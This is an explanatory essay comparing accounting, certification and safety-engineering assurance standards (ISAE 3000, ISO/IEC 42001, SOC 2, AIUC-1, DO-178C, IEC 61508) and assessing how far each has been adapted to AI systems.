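# Why assurance standards have not yet been adapted to AI, and what an AI standard would need first

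## What an assurance standard contains and what adapting one to AI would mean

In assurance, an independent party examines something against stated criteria and reports a conclusion that other people can rely on. The best-known example is the audit of a company's accounts. Investors and lenders cannot go through the books themselves, so an outside accountant does it and signs an opinion. Aviation, medical devices and information security have their own forms of assurance and their own standards for it. People often claim that nobody has yet formally adapted any of these standards to artificial intelligence (AI). Judging that claim requires knowing what an assurance standard contains and deciding what would count as adapting one.

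### The elements of an assurance engagement

The accounting profession's most general standard for this work is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants worldwide. It covers assurance on matters other than past financial statements, such as greenhouse gas emissions or compliance with a law. Audits of accounts have their own, more detailed standards, but the same document contains a framework that covers both. The framework divides every engagement (a single assurance job) into five elements: three parties, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a written report. These are easiest to see in a financial audit. Suppose a furniture maker has drawn up its annual accounts and wants a bank loan.

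The furniture maker's managers answer for its finances, so they are the responsible party. The audit firm is the practitioner. The bank and the shareholders are the intended users because they will act on the report. The company may hire and pay the audit firm and read the report, but it cannot be the only intended user. The practitioner cannot take either of the other two roles.

The subject matter has two layers. The IAASB calls the furniture maker's actual financial position the underlying subject matter, and the accounts that describe it the subject matter information. A misstatement is a difference between the accounts and what a proper measurement would have given. For an AI developer, the two layers might be how a model behaves and the error rate that the developer publishes for it. Accountants call the work an attestation engagement when someone other than the practitioner has done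 the measuring, and a direct engagement when the practitioner does it. The IAASB wrote the requirements of ISAE 3000 for attestation engagements and lets practitioners apply them to direct ones, "adapted and supplemented as necessary". An AI auditor who runs the tests personally, because the developer has published nothing to check, is therefore doing a direct engagement, which the standard covers less fully.

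Criteria are the benchmarks. For the furniture maker, they might be the International Financial Reporting Standards, which include rules on how to value unsold chairs. The IAASB asks that criteria be suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. It also asks that the intended users have access to them.

To gather evidence, the auditors might watch the stock count in the warehouse, write to the bank to confirm the cash balance and recalculate the depreciation on the machinery. The IAASB wants evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Generally, evidence from outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside, and seeing a control at work is more reliable than hearing about it. The auditors look for material misstatements, those that could reasonably be expected to influence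 users' decisions. A few euros missing from petty cash would not change the bank's decision about the loan, but it might change if the accounts included a warehouse's stock twice. Auditors may bring in outside experts for matters beyond their own knowledge, but the auditors remain solely responsible for the conclusion. Amendments from the IAASB (2026) change the rules on using such experts for engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026.

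The last element is the written report, which includes the conclusion. The report on the furniture maker would include the words "In our opinion, the financial statements present fairly, in all material respects", followed by references to the company's financial position and the reporting framework.

These elements also determine whether a practitioner can accept an engagement. Under ISAE 3000, the practitioner must first determine that the subject matter is appropriate and the criteria suitable, and must expect to be able to obtain the necessary evidence. If one of these conditions fails and nobody can fix it, the practitioner must decline the job as an assurance engagement. A law can compel the practitioner to go ahead anyway, but the report cannot then mention ISAE 3000. When the full engagement isn't possible, the practitioner can narrow it to an aspect for which suitable criteria exist,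 or can offer agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant carries out a list of checks and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. Some of what is now called AI auditing probably resembles agreed-upon procedures more than assurance.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor can be wrong, and the IAASB classifies engagements by how much of that risk remains. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces the risk of approving materially misstated information to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion like the one above. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and words the conclusion negatively, saying that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the information is materially misstated. The furniture maker's annual audit gives reasonable assurance, while a review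 of its half-year figures, which consists mostly of questioning management and comparing the figures with earlier periods, gives limited assurance.

The two levels of assurance also require different amounts of work. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner assesses where and how badly the information might be wrong, studies the company's internal controls over that information, and does more than ask staff to confirm that those controls exist. For limited assurance, the practitioner focuses on the areas where a material misstatement is likely and goes further only if something looks wrong. Even reasonable assurance does not mean certainty, because auditors work from samples and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

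Limited assurance can fall anywhere between a minimum that raises users' confidence by an amount that is "clearly more than inconsequential" and a level just below reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports can therefore reflect very different amounts of work.

It is tempting to think that a new field could start with limited assurance while its methods are still immature. The IAASB's rules leave less room for this than one might expect. A subject matter or a set of criteria that is unfit for reasonable assurance is equally unfit for limited assurance, and the threshold for what counts as material is the same at both levels. Nor may a practitioner who fails to find enough evidence for a reasonable conclusion switch to a limited one for that reason. The lower level allows for less evidence. It does nothing for a claim that nobody knows how to measure. (Proposals specific to AI sometimes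 use other scales, such as the four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).)

### Audit, testing, certification and accreditation

Outside accounting, much of this work is called conformity assessment. Its vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

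Assurance of an electric kettle can involve testing, auditing, certification and accreditation. Testing determines one or more characteristics of an object by a set procedure, such as measuring how much current leaks from the kettle's casing. An audit is broader. The auditor collects relevant information about the object and evaluates how far it meets requirements set before the audit began. In certification, an independent body reviews the results and issues a statement that the kettle meets the requirements. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that the certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. ISO writes many of the standards used in this process but certifies nobody. The process already exists for one part of AI, which is how organisations manage it. UKAS, the United Kingdom's national accreditation service, accredits bodies that certify companies against the AI management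 standard ISO/IEC 42001.

Accountants and ISO/IEC standards use some of the same terms differently. For accountants, "attestation" is an engagement in which someone other than the practitioner did the measuring, while ISO/IEC use it for issuing any statement that requirements are met. ISO/IEC also use "audit" to include a company's checks on itself. Policy writing uses "assurance" even more loosely. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) uses it for ways to measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is, including measurement by the firm that built the system. Accountants use the word only when the practitioner is independent.

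The traditions also differ in the period their conclusions cover. A certifier can keep a certificate valid by repeating the checks at intervals, which is called surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw it. An accountant's conclusion about a process usually covers only the period examined and gives no opinion on whether the process will keep working afterwards.

In both traditions, an assurance conclusion can concern either a product or the procedures of the company that makes it. A management system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 covers procedures, meaning an organisation's policies, allocation of responsibilities and handling of risk. Shea Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, gives the example of a company with excellent governance documents that still deploys a hiring model with biased outputs, which an audit of the management system would not catch. Brown works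 at BABL AI, a firm with a business interest in AI auditing, but the argument holds regardless of who makes it. Conversely, testing one version of a product on one day gives little information about the next version, whereas good procedures affect every version. Brown recommends using both kinds of assurance for their separate purposes.

The accounting standard is not limited to procedures. The IAASB's examples of possible subject matters include the capacity of a facility and, in an appendix from 2013, "the fitness for purpose of a software package".

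### The parts of an AI system

Applying any of this to AI requires knowing what there is to examine. A general-purpose model is essentially a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a model in stages, which overlap in practice. They first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet and clean them, filtering out duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, they run this data through the model and repeatedly adjust the weights until the model predicts well what comes next in a text. This stage uses most of the data and a great deal of computing power. In fine-tuning, they adjust the weights again by training the model on a smaller set of chosen material, such as example answers written by people, so that it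 follows instructions or suits a particular task.

An AI product is a system consisting of the model and everything that runs with it: standing instructions that the user may never see, filters on inputs and outputs, tools such as web search or a payment function, data sources, and settings. One common setting controls how much randomness enters the choice of each next word, which is partly why the same question can get different answers. According to the *Second Key Update* of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers combine safeguards in training, in deployment and in monitoring after release, so that one failure does less damage. A filter may block a harmful answer that the model alone would give, so a test of the model can produce different results from a test of the system.

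Behaviour can therefore change when a developer alters the weights, or when someone leaves the weights alone but rewrites the instructions, adds a tool or loosens a filter.

The people at each layer may also work for different companies. Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website. It may rent the model from a developer, write the instructions itself and buy the filter from a third firm. The responsible party was obvious for the furniture maker, but for the chatbot it depends on which part the auditor examines. The bank may be the responsible party for the whole system even though it cannot see the weights or the training data. Other roles can split up too. Brown notes that a specialist technical firm might do the measuring, and that a regulator or corporate customer might both commission the engagement and use the report.

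### Four questions for "formally adapted"

Accountants have already adapted their general assurance standard, ISAE 3000, to particular subjects. ISAE 3402 covers controls at companies that run services such as payroll for others. The IAASB describes it as supplementing ISAE 3000 without replacing it. The practitioner follows the general rules plus a set written for the subject, which includes minimum content for the criteria. The board also wrote ISAE 3410 for greenhouse gas statements. According to the trade magazine The Accountant, it decided in 2025 to retire that standard as it brought in ISSA 5000, a broader standard on sustainability. These precedents and the elements above raise four questions about any document proposed as an assurance standard for AI.

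1. Has a body with standard-setting authority issued it?
2. Does it contain criteria written for AI systems?
3. Does it contain instructions for gathering evidence from AI systems?
4. Does the conclusion it leads to concern the AI system itself?

A standard can get its authority from law. *Financial Assurance* (2024), by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, describes two private bodies in American financial audit that work under public oversight. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting standards, which the securities regulator recognises as generally accepted. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for auditors, subject to the regulator's approval. A standard can also get its authority from the standing and procedures of the body that issues it. Under the IAASB's test, criteria count as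 established if a recognised body of experts issues them through a transparent due process. ISO standards would qualify, although they are voluntary. A research paper or a company's own safety framework would not, however good its contents, unless such a body adopted it.

The American arrangement, in which one body decides what proper accounts look like and another decides how to check them, also shows why criteria and evidence need separate questions. A document could set out in detail how an AI system should behave but leave every auditor to invent the tests, or it could explain the testing well without setting a line between pass and fail. The object of the conclusion is the subject of the sentence that the auditor or certifier signs. If that subject is the organisation, the document may be a useful standard and still leave the system unassured.

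The answers may well differ with the kind of AI. A small image-recognition network that flags cracked parts on a production line has one job and one type of input, and its weights stay fixed after approval. Someone can define a correct answer, assemble test images that resemble the real ones, and expect the results to hold as long as the camera and the parts stay the same. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a general chatbot, does many tasks that its developer never listed, inside products that other companies configure, and its developer may replace it within months. *Mind the Gap*, a paper from Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation, makes a similar distinction. It says that some assurance mechanisms can already be applied to narrower AI applications and to company processes, while those for systems built on large language models are in their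 infancy. Each of the four questions therefore needs one answer for narrow components with fixed weights and another for general-purpose models.

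## What accountants and certification bodies have adapted so far

Accountants and certification bodies have four candidates for an AI assurance standard. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. SOC 2 is a report that US accountants write on the controls of companies that provide services to others. AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and use tools to take actions such as sending an email or changing a customer's record. ISAE 3000 is the accounting profession's general standard for assurance work, which an auditor can apply to AI directly.

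None of these standards meets all four criteria for formal adaptation. ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 are backed by recognised bodies, but they lead to conclusions about organisations and their controls rather than AI systems. AIUC-1 leads to a conclusion about an AI system, but its author is a start-up that also sells insurance on the agents it certifies. ISAE 3000 has the backing of a recognised body and allows a conclusion about an AI system, but it contains nothing specific to AI.

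### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

ISO and the IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, following the pattern of existing standards for quality management and information security. A company that wants a certificate must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people and society, audit itself, and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality, documentation during development and information for users. The company chooses the controls it needs and justifies its choices in a statement of applicability.

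The certifier audits in two stages. The auditors first read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to find out whether the company does what its documents describe. Suppose the developer that rents a chatbot model to a bank wants a certificate. One of the 38 controls requires the developer to define how it tests its AI systems and what results it will accept. The auditors might pick a recent release and ask for the test plan, the results and the approval, but they need not question the model themselves. If the plan allowed up to 10% wrong answers and the model gave 8%, the control worked. The auditors could object if the 10% limit contradicted the developer's own risk assessment, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit of its own.

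Certifiers follow the general requirements in ISO/IEC 17021-1, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025 adds requirements for AI, including requirements on auditors' competence. The certifier calculates the audit time for each client and records its reasons. In management system certification, it usually starts from the number of people whose work falls under the system, then adjusts for complexity, risk, outsourcing, the number of sites and similar factors. Headcount alone would be a poor guide to an AI company, because a team of thirty can run a model that millions of people use. The result is a number of days for examining the management system, and it does not determine how many times anyone runs the model.

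A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance visit at least once each calendar year except the year of recertification, and makes the first visit within twelve months of granting the certificate. At these visits, the auditors look at internal audits, complaints, corrections of earlier faults and changes to the management system, and sample the rest. The developer in the example could replace its model three times between visits and keep the certificate, as long as it followed its own procedure each time.

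ISO's rules limit what a company can claim on the basis of such a certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certified company may not put the certifier's mark on a product or use it in any other way that suggests the product itself conforms. Sensiba, an accounting firm that certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, points out that the standard does not measure whether an agent's safeguards work. Sensiba also sells AIUC-1 assessments, which gives it a reason to stress this gap, but the rule on marks supports its point.

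On the four questions, ISO/IEC 42001 has the authority. Its criteria are written for AI, but they cover how to manage AI, not how a system should behave. Auditors get instructions for examining an organisation but none for testing a model, and their conclusion is about the organisation. These answers are the same for a crack detector in a factory and for a general-purpose model, since the certifier examines neither. The formal adaptation of assurance standards to AI is complete for management systems, where accredited certifiers are at work, but it doesn't extend to the AI systems themselves.

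### SOC 2 and its 2026 drafts

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) created SOC 2 for companies that run computer systems their customers depend on, such as a firm that hosts other firms' payroll data. The company describes its system and states that its controls meet the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. An independent accountant then examines the description and the statement and gives an opinion with reasonable assurance. Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 audits* explains that a Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively. The accountants question staff, watch the controls at work, inspect records and repeat some of the controls themselves.

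A company that sells a customer-service chatbot might have a control requiring a second engineer to approve every change to the chatbot's standing instructions. For a Type 2 report, the accountant could list all the changes made over six months, select 25 and look for the approval of each. The report would describe the test and any exceptions, so a customer would learn more from it than from an ISO certificate, which is a short statement that a company conforms. But the customer still wouldn't learn whether the approved instructions produced good answers.

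The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) describes an exposure draft that merges overlapping criteria, removes some and adds others. New "points of focus" cover AI governance, model monitoring, manipulation of models through prompts, data poisoning, disclosure of AI-generated outputs, training data management and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. Most customers will therefore wait until 2028 for reports that follow them.

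The additions are points of focus, each of which falls under a criterion and lists something to consider when judging whether a company's controls meet it. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, the AICPA's guidance on the existing criteria does not require controls to address every point. The company and its auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion. If the AICPA keeps this approach, the point on prompt manipulation will inform the auditor's judgement, but a chatbot company with no control aimed specifically at the problem could still receive a clean opinion if the auditor thought its other controls met the criterion. To make a test for prompt manipulation compulsory, a drafter would have to put it in a criterion.

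The new points would also not change what the accountant gives an opinion on. An accountant who examines model monitoring can check that the company set thresholds, received alerts and acted on them. It is harder to judge within SOC 2 whether the thresholds were good, because the criteria refer back to the company's own objectives. The anonymous reference site stateofai.pages.dev quotes April 2026 guidance from Linford & Co, a US audit firm, that auditors "cannot provide reasonable assurance on the output of AI" but can provide it on the controls around the AI. According to the site, an auditor would examine whether a company tested for bias but would not give a view on whether the results were fair. This is a view of current practice, not a rule of the accounting profession, since the IAASB's own examples of possible subject matter include the fitness of a software package.

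In November 2026 the AICPA also proposed changes to the criteria for a company's description of its system, as O'Bannon (2026) reports in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*. Readers rely on this description to see what the auditor's opinion covers. Under the carve-out method, a chatbot company that rents its model can leave the developer's controls out of the examination if it discloses this and explains which controls it assumes the developer has. A clean SOC 2 report on a chatbot may thus cover the servers, passwords and change approvals but contain no evidence about the model. KPMG, the accounting firm, lists system descriptions among the parts of a SOC examination that AI may affect. For an AI service, a useful description would at least name the model and its version, identify who can change it, and list the tools and data it can access.

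SOC 2 provides better evidence than ISO/IEC 42001 because a Type 2 auditor tests particular controls over months and reports the results in a document the company can share with its customers. The AICPA has the standing to issue criteria and is consulting the public on them, but its AI-specific material is still a draft and offers only points to consider. A SOC 2 auditor's conclusion is about controls, which can be valuable for narrow components with fixed weights. If a laboratory has tested version 4 of a crack detector, and a SOC 2 auditor has confirmed that nobody could replace version 4 without approval, a customer can combine the two findings. For a general-purpose model, an auditor can confirm the same kind of control, but there is no accepted test of the model itself.

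### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) set out to fill that gap for agents. It launched publicly in July 2025 as an insurance start-up with 15 million dollars from investors, including Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). Its standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company governs AI as a whole, while an AIUC-1 assessment covers one deployment of an agent. Schellman was the first firm to audit against AIUC-1 and sells audits against both standards.

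As Schellman describes it, the process usually takes four to eight weeks. The client first chooses which agents the assessment will cover. AIUC's staff then compare the client's policies, documents and safeguards with the standard, and help the client close the gaps. Next, AIUC tests the agent in production with hostile scenarios. The tests cover made-up answers, data leaks, harmful outputs, unsafe tool use, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Finally, an outside audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the client meets the standard.

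Sensiba says that each agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts and that the auditor also reviews production code, configuration and logs. Fin, whose customer-service agent is certified, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a certificate lasts twelve months and that AIUC repeats the technical tests at least every three months. ISO certifiers visit far less often and don't run the agent.

Some AIUC-1 controls don't require a test. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists a society requirement that a company "implement or document" guardrails against the use of its AI for cyberattacks, and another with the same wording for catastrophic misuse. Documenting a guardrail is much easier than having one that works. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has written about earlier compliance schemes, advises buyers to look closely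 at the testing behind the safety and society controls, where documents alone can be enough. He also notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the client decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. A company could therefore get an accurate certificate for an agent that answers questions about opening hours, which would be of little use to customers who use a different agent that moves money.

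Zeltser's main concern is the number of roles that AIUC holds. It writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the audit firms and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Normally, an accreditation body with no stake in the scheme checks the certifier, but AIUC-1 has no such check. A buyer could easily miss this. BSI, a British certification company that audits operational controls for AIUC-1, advertises on its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that three national bodies accredit it, but that accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC has another conflict of interest because it helps clients close gaps and later tests its own advice. ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certifiers of management systems from offering consultancy on them for this reason.

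AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money when a certified agent causes damage. Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The founders have a point, because the rating agencies did not insure the bonds. But the strength of AIUC's incentive depends on its share of the losses. The incentive weakens if the certified company buys no policy from AIUC, if the policy excludes the harm in question, or if other insurers carry most of the risk. An insurer can also take on a risky client and charge a higher premium, which is sound insurance but doesn't help a bank that takes the certificate to mean the agent is safe. AIUC could let others check the founders' argument by publishing how much of the risk it keeps and how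 often certified agents lead to claims.

Other organisations have given AIUC-1 some credibility. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit body for computer security, lets companies show the AIUC-1 mark in its public registry of cloud and AI providers. The Alliance lists itself among the standard's technical contributors, along with Stanford, MIT and Google Cloud, so its endorsement is not entirely independent. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which helps it keep up with new attacks but leaves little time for public consultation. The AICPA's comment period on the SOC 2 draft, for example, lasts most of a quarter.

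The AICPA gave its own endorsement in October 2026. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the AICPA and AIUC present their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as a SOC 2 examination combined with AIUC-1. The two fit together because SOC 2 covers the company's general controls, including who can change the agent, and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent. Accountants have combined SOC 2 with outside criteria before, such as the HITRUST framework for health data.

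The joint offering is a commercial arrangement. It does not make AIUC-1 a standard of the accounting profession or turn its controls into established criteria in the IAASB's sense. An accountant whose opinion covered the controls would still have to judge for each engagement whether they were suitable, and would need to consider who wrote them when assessing their neutrality. The accountant would also have to decide how far to rely on tests that AIUC had run.

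AIUC-1 therefore fails the question about authority but does well on the others. Its criteria are specific to AI, it includes a testing programme, and its conclusion is about a particular agent. It is the closest this part of the field has come to an adapted standard, but it covers only deployed agents. If a bank and an airline build agents on the same general-purpose model, each needs its own certificate, and neither certificate covers the model. The scheme also doesn't cover the crack detector, because it isn't an agent.

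### Whether ISAE 3000 is enough

Shea Brown of BABL AI thinks a new framework is largely unnecessary because ISAE 3000 already is the framework, and only the content for AI is missing. Much of this is right. ISAE 3000 has the general rules an AI auditor needs, such as those on evidence, materiality and the wording of conclusions, and nothing in it excludes AI. AI researchers who write new audit frameworks from scratch risk repeating work that accountants finished long ago, and probably doing it worse.

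Other accountants put more weight on the lack of agreed criteria. Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* says that auditors may provide assurance on either the governance of an AI system or its functionality, but that it can be hard to decide which criteria to use without a comprehensive framework. One interviewee compares an AI that helps to book a holiday with one that performs heart surgery. The two differ enormously in how much error is tolerable and in which attributes matter. Under ISAE 3000, the company and its auditor can choose those attributes for a single engagement.

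Suppose two accountants examine two banks' chatbots for wrong advice. The first accountant's criterion is that the chatbot misstates a fee in fewer than 1% of 500 ordinary customer questions. The second accountant's criterion is that fewer than 5% of 200 attempts to talk the chatbot into a false statement succeed. Both criteria could be suitable, and each accountant would disclose the criterion used and could correctly conclude that the chatbot met it "in all material respects". But a customer could not tell from the two reports which chatbot was safer, and a regulator could not set a minimum by requiring "an ISAE 3000 opinion". A company could also choose the criterion that its chatbot was most likely to meet.

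New York City's Local Law 144 gives auditors of automated hiring tools a defined measure to calculate. An employer that uses such a tool must have had a bias audit by an independent auditor within the preceding year. For tools that select candidates, the city's rules define a group's impact ratio as its selection rate (the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward) divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. If a tool moves forward 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Two auditors with the same data get the same figure, and an applicant can compare two employers. But the city sets no minimum ratio. An accountant could therefore give an ISAE 3000 opinion that the employer calculated 0.75 correctly, but would need a further criterion to call the tool fair.

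The history of sustainability reporting partly supports Brown's claim that work can start without a dedicated standard. Practitioners gave assurance on sustainability reports under ISAE 3000 for years, but many of those reports followed published reporting frameworks, which gave practitioners shared criteria. The profession still wanted more detailed rules. RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards* dates the international standard on sustainability assurance, ISSA 5000, to November 2024. In 2026, the AICPA proposed a rewrite of its general attestation standards, to take effect in 2029, with two new subject-specific sections, both about sustainability. AI has no such section, and many accounting firms are still only exploring AI assurance as a service, according to CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*.

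Brown and the critics agree that the content is missing, but they disagree about how much of the job it makes up. The requirements of ISAE 3000 support the critics on this point. A practitioner has to find suitable criteria before accepting an engagement, so a lack of criteria can prevent the work from starting. Guidance on gathering evidence is also missing. ISAE 3000 requires accountants to obtain sufficient appropriate evidence, but it doesn't cover how often to repeat a question to a chatbot that answers differently each time, or what to do when the developer changes the model halfway through the tests. For greenhouse gases, the IAASB wrote instructions of that kind into a separate standard.

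ISAE 3000 has the necessary authority and allows a conclusion about the system itself, but it falls short on criteria and evidence for AI. An accountant could still use it today for the crack detector, because the factory can define and count missed cracks, or for a published impact ratio. For a general-purpose model, the accountant would have to limit the engagement to one aspect with suitable criteria, such as the error rate on a named test, and word the conclusion so that nobody mistakes it for an opinion on the whole model.

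## What safety engineering has adapted so far

Accountants and certifiers mostly examine how a company works. Safety engineers also have to judge the product, because a well-run company can still build an aircraft that crashes. Their standards specify in much more detail than ISAE 3000 what evidence to collect and how much is enough. Committees have been trying to adapt these standards to machine learning since 2019, and for some narrow components they have made more progress than the accountants.

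### Aviation software under DO-178C

Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard from December 2011, as the way to show that software on board an aircraft is fit to fly. It sets objectives for writing and testing the software, and the authority checks that the developer has met them.

Suppose an aircraft maker wants software that warns pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. The engineers first work out how bad it would be if the software failed. The severity determines the software's level: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) or E (no effect on safety). All later work depends on this step, and underestimating the severity can contribute to a disaster, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

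The engineers then write requirements. One might be that the software shall sound the warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet, the flaps are in the landing position and the wheels are not locked down. They break this into more detailed requirements, until a programmer can write the code without further information. They also record which code implements each requirement and which test checks it. This traceability lets a reviewer find the code that implements a requirement, or the requirement that explains a line of code. If no requirement explains a line, the engineers must justify it or remove it.

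Next, the engineers write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run. According to an older report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), this measurement, called structural coverage, indicates how complete the tests are and helps show that the software has no unintended function. If some lines never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the lines should not be there.

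The coverage rules get stricter as the level rises. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* and LDRA's *DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis*, both from firms that sell testing tools, set out the differences. At Level D, the tests only have to cover the requirements. At Level C, they must also run every statement in the code. For the landing warning, one test would do that, with the aircraft low, the flaps set for landing and the wheels unlocked. At Level B, every decision must come out both ways, so the engineers need a second test in which the warning stays silent. At Level A, they must show that each condition can change the result by itself. That takes four tests, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which only one fails. If the programmer had forgotten to check the flaps, the warning would sound in the test with the flaps up, and the engineers would find the mistake.

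According to Rapita Systems, DO-178C has 62 objectives at Level C, 69 at Level B and 71 at Level A, and at the higher levels someone other than the author has to check more of the work. Each level corresponds to a tolerable failure rate for the aircraft system, which at Level A is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Nobody calculates such a rate for the software itself, and no practical amount of testing could demonstrate it, so confidence in the software comes from following the steps the standard requires. DO-178C explains little about why these steps should make software safe, so NASA researchers wrote out the implied argument in a later report for the FAA. That argument matters to anyone replacing a step for AI, because the replacement has to serve the same purpose.

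### Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, including those that run on software, and several industries have derived their own versions from it. It covers safety functions, which bring equipment into a safe state, or keep it there, when a particular danger arises. In a chemical plant, for example, one might close a valve when reactor pressure gets too high.

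The plant's engineers have to decide how reliable this function must be. Suppose the pressure gets too high once every 5 years, and the company and its regulator will tolerate one burst reactor in 10,000 years. The function must then act 2,000 times in that period and may fail only once. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs), and this one falls into SIL 3.

| Level | Failures when needed, for functions that rarely act | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
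|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Engineers can estimate how often valves and sensors fail from records of past failures. Software doesn't wear out, but its mistakes are present in every copy from the first day and can only be fixed by changing the design. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for developing, reviewing and testing software, which get stricter as the safety integrity level rises. As in aviation, the target is a number, but confidence that the software meets it comes from requirements, traceability and tests.

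### Where these steps fail for a trained network

If the aircraft maker wants a neural network that finds the runway in camera images, some of the usual steps stop working. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* explains which ones. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote it, are engineers at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which all have an interest in getting such systems approved.

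The first difficulty is with requirements. The engineers can still write a requirement for the whole task, for example that the network must find the runway in 99% of daytime approaches. They can't write the detailed requirements below it, because nobody knows how to specify which combinations of pixels make up a runway. The network learns this from example images. If none of the images shows a wet runway at dusk, the network may fail to recognize one, and a reviewer couldn't find that gap by reading the requirements.

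Traceability is the next thing to fail. In the landing warning, a reviewer can point to the line of code that contains the number 500, but nobody can point to the weights that make the runway network recognise wet runways. The network may have millions of weights, and each behaviour depends on many of them, which also contribute to other behaviours. A reviewer therefore can't search for weights that trace to no requirement, as they would for lines of code. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) lists five problems with verifying AI, including this entanglement of behaviours and the lack of a specification written in advance.

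Structural coverage can still be measured for a neural network, but it can no longer reveal a missing test or an unintended function. The program that runs the network is a series of multiplications and additions that is much the same for every image, so a single image, whatever it shows, exercises practically all of it. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that one test can give 100% coverage.

A network with frozen weights responds consistently to similar images, so randomness is not the problem, and the network is easier to test than a chatbot. DO-178C still works for the program that runs the network. Engineers can check that this program multiplies correctly and that the small computer on the aircraft gives the same results as the large machines used for training. But they no longer have their main evidence that the network does what they intended and nothing else.

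### Machine learning in aviation

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee on this problem in 2019. The committee first published a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, explaining why engineers could not rely on the existing standards. It has since been writing a new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed guidance that uses many of the same concepts.

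The most important of these concepts is learning assurance, which means showing that the developer has found and corrected the errors in the learning process and that the network performs well enough on data it has not seen. For the runway network, the engineers would first define an operating domain, such as paved runways in daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility. They would then set requirements for the data, such as a minimum number of correctly labelled images for each type of runway, weather and angle of approach. After training, they would test the network on images they had kept out of training. Finally, they would freeze the network, transfer it to the aircraft's computer and check that it still performed as well. DO-178C would then apply as before.

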